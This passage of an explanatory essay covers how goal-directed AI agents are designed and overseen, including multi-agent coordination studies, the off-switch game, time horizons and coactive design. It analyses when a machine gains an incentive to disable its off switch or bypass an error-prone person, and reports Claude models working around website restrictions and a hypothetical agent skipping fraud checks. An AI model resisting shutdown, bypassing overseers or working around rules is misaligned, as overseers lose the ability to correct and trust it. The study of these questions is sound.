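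Lack of information explains only some of the failures. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to move routine appointments so that urgent patients could be seen. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 teams often failed to book the patient in time, but in 80 per cent of those failures at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. In another setting, agents placed group orders and bookings that were meant to respect a particular user's request. The agent making the final commitment had been sent that request in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, but had it in view when committing in only 47 to 67 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked agents from checking out before reading all messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 45 per cent when they changed nothing.

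No agent in these teams had the group's goal. Each had its own user's request, and the researchers measured the team against a total that they had defined. A low score therefore shows that agents which each pursue a reasonable goal don't automatically form a system that pursues the total, not that the team tried and failed to maximise it.

The remedies suggest that separate agents can form an effective whole if something gives them a common priority and they act on it. In the computing setting, the researchers added an agent to lead the team and told it to get the most valuable work done. Teams serving four or eight users then beat the coordinator, though the largest teams still didn't. A leader wasn't always necessary. In a setting where four agents competed to get code changes merged before a deadline, Opus 5 agents did about as well without one if they all knew the order of priority. In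 the clinic, better instructions to every agent raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's 84.3.

Agents with identical information may still need a way to avoid all doing the same thing. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with groups of nine agents, each of which could send one request to resource A or B, or wait. To complete all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. When every agent in a group received the same number in its prompt, the agents tended to react alike. With the model Sol, 17 of 24 groups sent all nine requests to A and completed six jobs. The other seven groups sent nearly all of their requests elsewhere and completed between two and four jobs.

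The researchers then redistributed the same 24 numbers so that each agent in a group had a different one. Across all the groups, the agents chose A 158 times out of 216, compared with 160 before, but nine groups now completed all eight jobs. The individual agents were no better at choosing, so counting their choices would not have predicted the groups' improvement. This result holds only for this set of numbers and this way of distributing them.

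## Machines that take their goals from a person

Sumner decided what the rewrite of Bun was for, and copies of Claude did most of the work. Rohin Shah had considered this kind of arrangement around the start of 2019, when he responded to the argument that people build AI to help them reach their goals, so they will naturally build AI that is goal-directed. Shah, who had already argued that an agent can be coherent without having goals, replied that this shows only that people will want the person and the AI together to be goal-directed, and that the AI need not be goal-directed by itself.

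Shah's example is an agent that gets new instructions from a person every day and plans only how to carry them out that day. Suppose a manager wants to open a warehouse within a year. On Monday the manager has the agent compare sites, and on Tuesday the agent writes to the owner of the best one. If the manager falls ill on Wednesday, the agent does nothing more about the warehouse. Yet the manager and agent together would find another site if the owner refused to sell, so on the tendency account the pair has the goal of opening a warehouse.

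Shah didn't claim this arrangement was safe, since a very capable agent could do great harm in a day. Shah also conceded that someone with a far more intelligent machine would probably do best to leave most decisions to it, in which case the machine might look mostly goal-directed anyway.

Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, suggests some related designs, including one in which many AI services each work for a limited time. A planner might spend an hour writing a long-term plan, and an executor might spend an hour on the next step and leave instructions for the one after. But if the instructions are good enough, a chain of such services could work toward one end for years without a person, much as a team can finish a house even if no builder works on it from start to finish. In the daily arrangement, by contrast, the long-term goal stays with the person because they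 choose the task each morning.

### Whatever the user wants

Rohin Shah distinguished having a goal from borrowing one. An assistant that serves Shah will pursue X as long as he does, and will switch to Y when he switches. Shah thought such an assistant was directed less at X than at "whatever goal Rohin has". An observer can tell which kind of goal a machine has by changing what the person wants and seeing whether the machine follows, as with the machine that followed a person's signals toward or away from food.

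The difference matters because of instrumental subgoals, such as getting resources or staying switched on, which help with many different goals. An agent with the fixed goal of opening a warehouse has a reason to stop its owner from giving it another goal, because the warehouse would then be less likely to open. An assistant that pursues whatever its owner wants has no such reason, because opening a warehouse no longer serves its purpose once the owner loses interest in warehouses.

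In the discussion under Shah's essay, Steven Byrnes compared helping a person achieve her goals with making a racing car go as fast as possible. Both require close study, whether of the food the person likes or of how the engine responds to different fuels. Byrnes saw no fundamental difference between them, except that helping the person doesn't seem to lead to the troublesome subgoals, and Shah agreed.

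This may be too optimistic. Shah accepted that the assistant would adopt its user's subgoals and so acquire resources in the ways it had seen the user acquire them. An assistant to someone who wants power will therefore seek power for that person. Some subgoals could also arise indirectly. An assistant that succeeds when its user's wishes are fulfilled has a reason to prevent a stranger from switching it off, and it could succeed by steering the user toward wishes that are easy to fulfill.

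Another participant asked Shah what would make the assistant switch from X to Y. If a developer trains a network to copy someone who is pursuing X and then stops training it, the network will presumably keep pursuing X after the person switches to Y. Shah agreed, but had been imagining a system that keeps learning from the person. A prompt can give a language-model agent a new goal without further training, but in Liu and colleagues' tests, models often continued the old task after the researchers had replaced it with a new one.

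### Imitating someone who has goals

Shah gave imitation as a way to build a capable agent that isn't goal-directed. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubted this. He argued that if the person being imitated is goal-directed, the imitator can predict what that person would do in a new situation only by reasoning in a similar way. For example, an imitator of a chess player can't rely on remembered moves in a position the player never faced, so it has to work out which moves would help the player win. Dai thought that an imitator unable to do this would be more like a tool than an agent.

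Shah replied that people are only partly goal-directed, so an imitation of a person would be only partly goal-directed too. Another participant pointed out that a person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own goals, whereas a more capable imitator is only supposed to get better at copying the original person.

Dai is probably right that an imitator that copes with new situations must contain something that works toward ends, and on the representation account it may well have explicit goals. But those ends might not change when the person's do. Langosco and colleagues' maze network learned to go to a corner because the cheese was always there during training. Similarly, if a manager wanted only warehouses throughout the training period, "do what the manager wants" and "open warehouses" would fit the record equally well, and nobody could tell which the imitator had learned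 until the manager wanted something else.

### What customers pay for

Katja Grace later questioned whether economic pressure favours AI that is goal-directed in a sense strong enough to be dangerous. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that it clearly favours behavioural goal-directedness, by which they meant reliably achieving outcomes. They added a caveat, very close to Shah's argument, that a company could build an oracle that only suggests plans for people to carry out if they wish. The oracle wouldn't ensure any outcome by itself, but the people and the oracle together would be goal-directed.

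It is unclear how much of the pair's work companies will hand to the machine, but they have commercial reasons to hand over a lot. Shah granted that pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for an AI system to find solutions that people haven't thought of, such as an AlphaGo move that surprised expert players. Another reason is speed: by 2012, some weapons that shoot down incoming rockets left their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, and anyone competing with such a system has an incentive to remove the operator.

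Dai argued that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free", while the alternatives have to be both efficient and safe, and competition may make them resemble goal-directed agents. Shah answered that a system is less efficient if it has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and hoped to convince the people who might build one of this. Shah admitted that they might build it anyway, because they underestimated the danger or were in a race.

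A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply objected that a person and an AI can carry out the person's goals only if the person can control the AI. The reader thought markets would tend to supply this control, since customers want power they can direct. Cars, for instance, have become both much more powerful and much safer.

Control is an important condition on Shah's argument. If the machine ignores the person's corrections, the two may still reliably reach some end, but it won't be the person's. The comparison with cars is less reassuring, because markets reward control over the things that customers can check. A driver notices immediately when a car doesn't steer, but a customer who received o3's program, with its almost infinitely fast running time, might have been delighted with it.

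### The off-switch game

An assistance game, known technically as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model of a machine that takes its goals from a person. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, which is how good the outcome is for the person. The machine doesn't know the person's utility function, so it starts with a probability for each possible function and learns from what the person does. Shah counts a machine that maximises a known utility function as clearly goal-directed, and one that doesn't maximise any simple function as not goal-directed. A machine in an assistance game falls between them, because it pursues a goal that comes from someone else.

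Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very simple assistance game to ask whether such a machine would let a person switch it off. Many people had argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In the game, the machine has an action in mind and moves first. It has three options:

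- act at once, bypassing the person;
- tell the person what it proposes and wait, so that the person can allow the action or switch the machine off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +4 to the person with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4

If the machine waits, and the person knows whether the action is good, the person will allow it when it is worth +4 and press the switch when it is worth −5. Waiting is therefore worth

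0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

The machine does better by 2.0 if it leaves the switch alone, because the person has information that the machine lacks and the switch lets the machine benefit from it. The machine places no value on being on or off for its own sake.

The gain disappears if use of the switch doesn't depend on whether the action is good. If lightning or a person choosing at random would turn the machine off half the time, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A machine that treats its user's decisions as random events would therefore do better to disable the switch.

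Real people fall between these two cases. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

This falls below 0.4, the value of acting at once, when e is more than about 0.45. A person who does only slightly better than a coin toss is still worth consulting only because the machine is so uncertain. If the machine assigns probability p to the action being good, and the stakes stay the same, waiting is better than acting at once only when e is below 5(1 − p)/(5 − p).

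| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Any error at all |

The last row illustrates a general result proved by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the machine is certain what the person's preferences are, waiting is its best option only if the person is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about its goal and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

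The kind of mistake the person makes also matters, because the machine has a reason to bypass the person only if the person blocks good actions. If the person sometimes approves bad actions but never blocks good ones, waiting is worth 2.4 − 2e, which never falls below 0.4 however careless the person is, so the machine has no reason to disable the switch. But the switch then gives little protection. The user in Woods's example, who was afraid to overrule the diagnostic program, was in a similar position.

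In their own analysis of human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the machine's next best option is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, E is the average over the machine's beliefs, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrides the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains from the overrides not being random, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is the loss the overrides would cause if they were random.

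### What the result assumes

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The machine's aim really is to do what is good for the person.
- The person has roughly consistent preferences and understands the proposal well enough to judge it.
- The machine's probabilities are reasonable.
- There is only one decision, and waiting costs nothing.
- The machine has no other way to find out what the person wants.

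Byrnes questioned the first, asking how a developer can make sure that the machine's goal is for people to get what they want, and not some substitute that differs from it in new situations. Shah called this a reasonable criticism. The machine has to infer preferences from behaviour, and if it does so inaccurately, which Shah thought quite likely, it will learn a different goal, possibly a catastrophic one. The off-switch game doesn't address this problem, because its payoffs already give the machine the right goal.

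Other papers examine the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original treatment of beliefs and errors typically unrealistic, and works out what the machine will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The answer depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the machine uses it to estimate how much the person values the possible outcomes. If the person is not fully rational, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough. In the worked example, a machine that is only 60 per cent sure still does better by acting at once if the person is wrong half the time.

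Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that a machine that could learn about the person's preferences in another way might disable its off switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. In the worked example, perfect information from another source would also be worth 2.4, more than the machine could get by waiting for a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

A machine that learns about its user moves down the table even if it disables nothing. After a few years it might be 99 per cent sure of most of its proposals, and would have a reason to bypass anyone who is wrong more than about one time in eighty. This would be fine if the machine's confidence were justified, but the off switch is most useful when the machine is confident and wrong.

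One remedy is to build a machine that stays uncertain whatever it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, because it can no longer choose well between its options. The loss is greater when it has more options. Developers can also train a model to accept being stopped whatever it calculates, which differs from giving it an incentive to be stopped.

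### Dividing the work by the day

When Shah proposed giving an agent new instructions every day, no AI system could plan and carry out a skilled person's full day of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models now succeed half the time at tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, or more than three eight-hour days. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

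METR calls this figure a time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first measures how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The time horizon measures a task's difficulty in human time, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

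An agent that worked four times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in under seven. Someone who gave it instructions each morning would be delegating more than three days of skilled work at a time, including every decision that a human employee might have discussed with a manager at the end of each day. Daily instructions would still limit how long the agent worked without hearing from the person, but its plans could cover more than a person could do in a day.

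But the 27-hour figure overstates how much work people can safely delegate. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon for 80 per cent success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50 per cent. If that ratio still holds, the 80 per cent horizon is now a little over five hours. The tasks in METR's established collection are also mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work. METR likens its human times to a new hire's, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

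Equal multiples of human time are also not equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This flat stretch can't explain the recent growth from one hour to 27 hours, which lies above it.

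Records of real work give much shorter times. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's measurements from other benchmark scores. The extrapolation gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours for 80 per cent success on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times when Naam compared the same models in both settings.

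OpenAI's results also vary greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a division of labour much like Shah's. Agents carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

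A day is therefore too long to leave an agent alone with messy work, though in that time it can finish several days' worth of well-defined work. Keeping the goal with the person depends on how much the agent decides between chances to correct it. Larger pieces of work are also harder to judge. A manager with half an hour to review three days' worth of work will probably make more mistakes than one who reviews a day's worth at a time. In the off-switch game, a machine that is 90 per cent sure of its plan has a reason to bypass the manager if the manager is wrong more than 12 per cent of the time.

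## What goal-directedness means for design

The design of a human-machine system affects how much harm a manager's mistakes in reviewing an agent's work can do. The designer has to decide how the person and the machine will reach the goal together and how much of the work to leave to the machine. These decisions can conflict. A machine that keeps going despite obstacles recovers from more problems by itself, but it may also keep going when the person would want it to stop.

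### Dividing the work by ability

The traditional way to divide a job between people and machines is to split it into tasks and give each task to whichever does it better. Human factors engineers associate this method with the psychologist Paul Fitts, whose list of human and machine strengths they nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated underwater robots, proposed a ten-level scale of automation, from level 1, where a person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

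*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) argues that such lists and levels are a poor guide to designing a team, mainly because giving a task to a machine changes the tasks that remain. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog. The dog takes over finding a safe path, but its owner now has the new task of controlling where it leads them. Similarly, Woods's diagnostic program took over the diagnosis but left its user with the new and difficult task of judging the program's answers.

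Whether the human or the machine is better suited to a task can also change from moment to moment. A robot may walk across flat ground without help but need an operator among debris. Engineers responded with systems that reassign tasks during operation, but someone still has to work out what to reassign and when, and the effect on the rest of the system is hard to predict.

The level of automation doesn't reliably show who controls the outcome, either. At level 3, near the bottom of the scale, the computer narrows the choice to a few options and the person picks one. If a program shortlists five of 500 job applicants, the manager makes the final decision but can't hire anyone the program left out. The level also depends on how the designer defines the task. A car that can follow a road but can't cope with traffic is only partly autonomous if the task is driving, but fully autonomous if the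 task is following an empty road.

Designers still need to divide the tasks between human and machine, but this only settles who does what when everything goes well. Many errors occur between two tasks, or need one partner to notice them and the other to correct them, and a list of each partner's separate abilities doesn't cover these errors.

### Coactive design

Coactive design starts from how the partners depend on each other. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, as when a robot can't lift a load without help. The rest is optional but useful. For example, one partner might warn the other or report that the work is running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how well they handle the optional kind.

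The designer works through four steps.

1. Break the job into small tasks and list the knowledge, skills and abilities each one needs.
2. For each partner, record whether it can do the task reliably, unreliably, only with help, or not at all.
3. Record whether the other partner could help, and whether that help would be essential, make success more likely, or just save time.
4. For each kind of help worth supporting, work out what the partners need to know about each other and how they can influence each other.

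The last step produces requirements of three kinds, which apply to the person as well as the machine.

- **Observability:** each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's condition and of what the other knows about the task and surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each partner's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on them when planning.
- **Directability:** each partner can influence what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a timely piece of information.

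For example, the roboticist Terrence Fong built a robot that could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. An operator had to see the obstacle to help, so the robot sent a picture to a handheld device. The robot also had to ask predictably when it was unsure, and use the operator's yes or no to choose its route. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

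A robot can send its operator too much information. If it sent a picture of every pebble, the operator would soon ignore its pictures. Johnson and colleagues therefore aim for just enough of each property to support the help the designer has chosen.

### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Twenty-six teams qualified to operate a simulated humanoid robot over a network. The robot had to cross mud, hills and debris; attach a hose to a spigot and turn a valve; and get into a car, drive it and get out. Each team had five 30-minute attempts at each task. DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second and limited how much data the teams could send, partly to encourage the teams to make their robots autonomous.

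Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. It won with 52 out of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so IHMC did not win by falling less often.

The hose task shows where some of the advantage may have come from. The robot couldn't recognise the hose or check its own grip. The team first recorded the movements of a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay them. This often failed because nobody could check the grip along the way. In the next version, the operator could preview each step but had to abandon the script if something went wrong. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip steps.

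In the competition, the team ran about ten scripts in each hose attempt, and half of them needed no intervention. The operator paused the scripts to check them nine times per attempt on average and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts (16 per cent) still failed, but the operator and robot recovered every time by trying again or doing something else. If each script had independently had that chance of failing, and any failure had ended the attempt, only about 17 per cent of attempts would have completed ten scripts.

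Simplifying the operator's screen by removing rarely used controls would have removed an essential one. For 99 per cent of arm commands, the operator dragged into place a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm couldn't reach that position. The other 1 per cent required moving individual joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of its five attempts at the hose task.

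One team's victory is weak evidence for a design method, because the teams differed in many other ways. IHMC, for example, had put a great deal of work into its walking software. The three versions of the hose script are stronger evidence, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator's ability to intervene increased. But this evidence comes from the team's own account of its development work, not from a controlled experiment.

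### Making up for a silent machine

People often work out for themselves what a machine doesn't report. In the hose task, the robot gave no warning when its estimate of its own position drifted. The operator noticed because a virtual hose on the screen slipped out of line with the real one in the video, and dragged the virtual hose back into place. Johnson and colleagues count 34 such adjustments in the five attempts. The operator also changed the viewpoint an average of 34 times per attempt, partly because the robot's hand hid the hose while closing around it.

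This was possible because the team had built a screen that showed the drift. By contrast, in a 2007 field study by Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen, which Johnson and colleagues cite, scientists directing a robot in a desert couldn't watch it carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong. They were also unsure why the robot had made some of its decisions.

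A designer who looks only at success rates might conclude that the operator did little and could safely leave, because an attempt counts as a success even if the operator corrected seven mistakes during it. Recording the corrections, as the IHMC team did, avoids this error.

### When combinations beat their members

Competitions and field studies show what particular teams did. To look for a general pattern, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found, and these reported 106 experiments and 370 separate comparisons.

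Each result is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
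| The same, in tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but using whichever of the two was better alone would have worked better still. The gain in creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and choices was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

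Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They point to experiments by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues that used the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent.

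A rough calculation supports the suggestion. If people and the AI make mistakes independently, and people keep any answer on which they both agree, the combined scores imply that people chose correctly in about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI over reviews and 86 per cent of those over birds. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69 per cent of the disagreements over reviews. People's judgement about whom to trust therefore made the review results worse and the bird results better.

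The meta-analysis doesn't contradict the result from the robot competition, because it includes only tasks that each partner can attempt alone. It leaves out tasks that need both, such as guiding a robot that can't recognise a hose. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, which is the arrangement Woods criticised in the 1980s. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each partner in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but with so few experiments it could easily be chance.

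People in these experiments also had little chance to learn about their partner. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026). The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

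When people had both explanations and feedback, the human-machine combination tended to outperform the better of the two alone (estimated g = 0.30), but when they had explanations without feedback, it did worse (g = −0.31). An explanation may sound convincing whether or not the answer is right, and people can learn how far to trust it only by finding out whether the answers were right. In coactive design terms, an explanation makes the machine more observable, but people need to see results before they can predict when it will be wrong.

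The evidence for this is tentative. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study varied only feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that isolate its effect. Meanwhile, telling users how their past decisions turned out is an easy precaution, at least in jobs where the right answer becomes known soon enough.

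### Meaningful human control

A person and a machine can reliably reach their goal together and still do harm for which nobody is prepared to take responsibility. This worry arose in the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" but had no detailed account of what it meant. Having a person present is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on helps cause an attack without being in a position to judge it.

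Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions that a system must meet.

- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its human operators, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, it would have behaved differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

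Good results don't establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, apparently without error, by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The maze network that went to the corner instead of the cheese had the same fault. In both cases, the way to test for the fault was to change the circumstances.

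Tracking requires a system to respond to reasons rather than orders, and those reasons may belong to someone other than the user. A self-driving car that ignores an unaccompanied toddler's commands can still be under meaningful human control if it responds to traffic laws and to what the child's parents have good reason to want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding whose reasons count is a moral question, and add that control does not guarantee good conduct. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know can't comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under control and the commander is to blame.

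Tracing can fail even when several careful people are involved. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails here because it requires at least one person who both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The remedy may be to train the commanders or programmers rather than to change the machine.

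Designers can also meet the tracking condition by changing the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists could remain under control on a road where it has its own lane. Adding a lane costs money, but changing the surroundings is often easier than teaching the machine to handle every case.

Neither condition comes with a way to measure whether a system meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, because some uses should require more reliability than others. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding gaps in a design than for certifying that it has none.

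### How much to leave to the machine

A designer can make a machine less goal-directed, or keep its goals within bounds, in several ways, each of which gives up something useful.

Limiting an agent's task to a set period, as in Shah's proposal of daily instructions, leaves the long-term goal with the person. But at each handover, the next agent has to reconstruct the plan from notes or a log, and it may inherit mistakes from them, as several models did when they took over from one that had drifted from its goal.

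A limit on scope restricts the subjects a machine deals with, or the tools and information it can reach. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours systems that focus on particular problems and work within limits over an unbounded, highly autonomous system. A machine with a narrow scope can still be strongly goal-directed. A chess program tries as hard as it can to win, and is harmless because it can only move pieces. The drawback of limiting scope is that many problems extend beyond the limits. For example, an agent that can edit a shop's website but can't see its sales figures won't discover that a confusing button is driving customers away.

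Asking before acting uses the person's knowledge at the moment it matters. As in the off-switch game, this is worthwhile only if the person can tell good proposals from bad ones, and in practice it also takes time. A question pays for itself when

p × c × L > t

where p is the chance that the proposed action is bad, c is the chance that the person would catch it, L is the time a bad action would waste, and t is the time the person needs to answer. For an action with a 2 per cent chance of wasting five hours, and a person who catches 80 per cent of bad proposals, a question saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 = 4.8 minutes on average. That easily justifies a one-minute check. But if the agent asks so often that the person approves almost everything by habit and c falls to 10 per cent, the same question saves only 0.6 minutes.

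The designer must also decide what the system does when the user doesn't respond. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer acts only if the person approves, so the work stops when the person is away. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. Fong's robot, which decided for itself if nobody answered, was closer to level 6. Acting without an answer is sensible for driving past a bush but would be reckless for deleting a database.

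Letting a person stop the machine takes less of their time than making it wait for approval, because the machine carries on until someone intervenes. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a fast agent may finish before anyone does. Stopping can also do damage. If an agent is moving customer records from one system to another, a sudden halt may leave some records in both and others in neither. A good design therefore includes safe places to stop and a way to undo unfinished work.

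### Failing instead of working around a rule

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of rules for the company's own models. According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. THE Journal reported that it ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if they can complete it only by working around the rules.

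This asks for an unusual kind of goal-directedness. On the tendency account, a system is persistent if it gets around obstacles, and customers want an agent that persists when a program crashes or a file is missing. Under the draft, the same agent has to give up when the obstacle is a rule. It must therefore tell rules from other obstacles, which can be difficult. An agent that can't open a folder may have run into a deliberate restriction or an administrator's mistake, and the error message may be the same for both.

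Anthropic's experience suggests that current models don't always make this distinction or act on it. In October 2026 the company reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal tests. This limit on scope has the usual drawback that tests without the internet are less like the conditions in which customers use the models.

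Anthropic found and chose to describe these cases, so they don't show how often models respect a restriction. They do show that a written rule needs support from outside the model, such as permissions that the model can't change. However, a model that follows the rule in Microsoft's draft will sometimes abandon useful work because of an expired password. Reporting the obstacle to someone who can remove it makes the loss much smaller, because the task is then only delayed.

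### A machine that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further and propose removing the machine's goals altogether. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than a single confident answer. They suggest using the system to help with research and as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

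The main drawback of a system that only answers questions is that someone else has to act on the answers. The system can suggest an experiment, but a person or another machine has to run it, and commercial pressure favours products that do the whole task. Designers would also have to make sure that training rewarded the system only for accurate answers. If training also rewarded the effects of those answers, the system could learn to choose answers for their effects.

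If it is used as a guardrail, another system can do the acting, but that system is again an agent with goals, and the guardrail will raise false alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions is harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. About 91 per cent of the blocked actions would be harmless, and someone would have to sort through them or accept the lost work. That may be acceptable when the harm is severe, but not for an agent that corrects spelling.

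### An engineer and a coding agent

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent to make the checkout page load in under a second. The agent can edit a copy of the code and run tests, but only the engineer can release the result to customers.

The designer first specifies the target states. "The page loads in under a second" is not enough, because an empty page would qualify. The engineer also wants customers to pay the right price, the existing tests to pass and the fraud checks to run. The design should also accept an outcome in which the page is still slow, but nothing has broken and the agent has explained what stopped it. Otherwise, the agent can reach an acceptable outcome only by getting around any rule that blocks the work.

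The engineer then lists what is likely to go wrong and asks which part of the system would notice and correct it.

| Disturbance | What detects it | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| A change breaks the price calculation | The existing tests | The agent |
| A colleague edits the same file | The version-control system | The agent, or the engineer if the two changes have conflicting purposes |
| The agent needs customer data it has no permission to read | The access controls | The engineer, after the agent stops and reports it |
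| The agent speeds up the page by skipping the fraud check | No test; only a careful reader | The engineer, who also adds a test |
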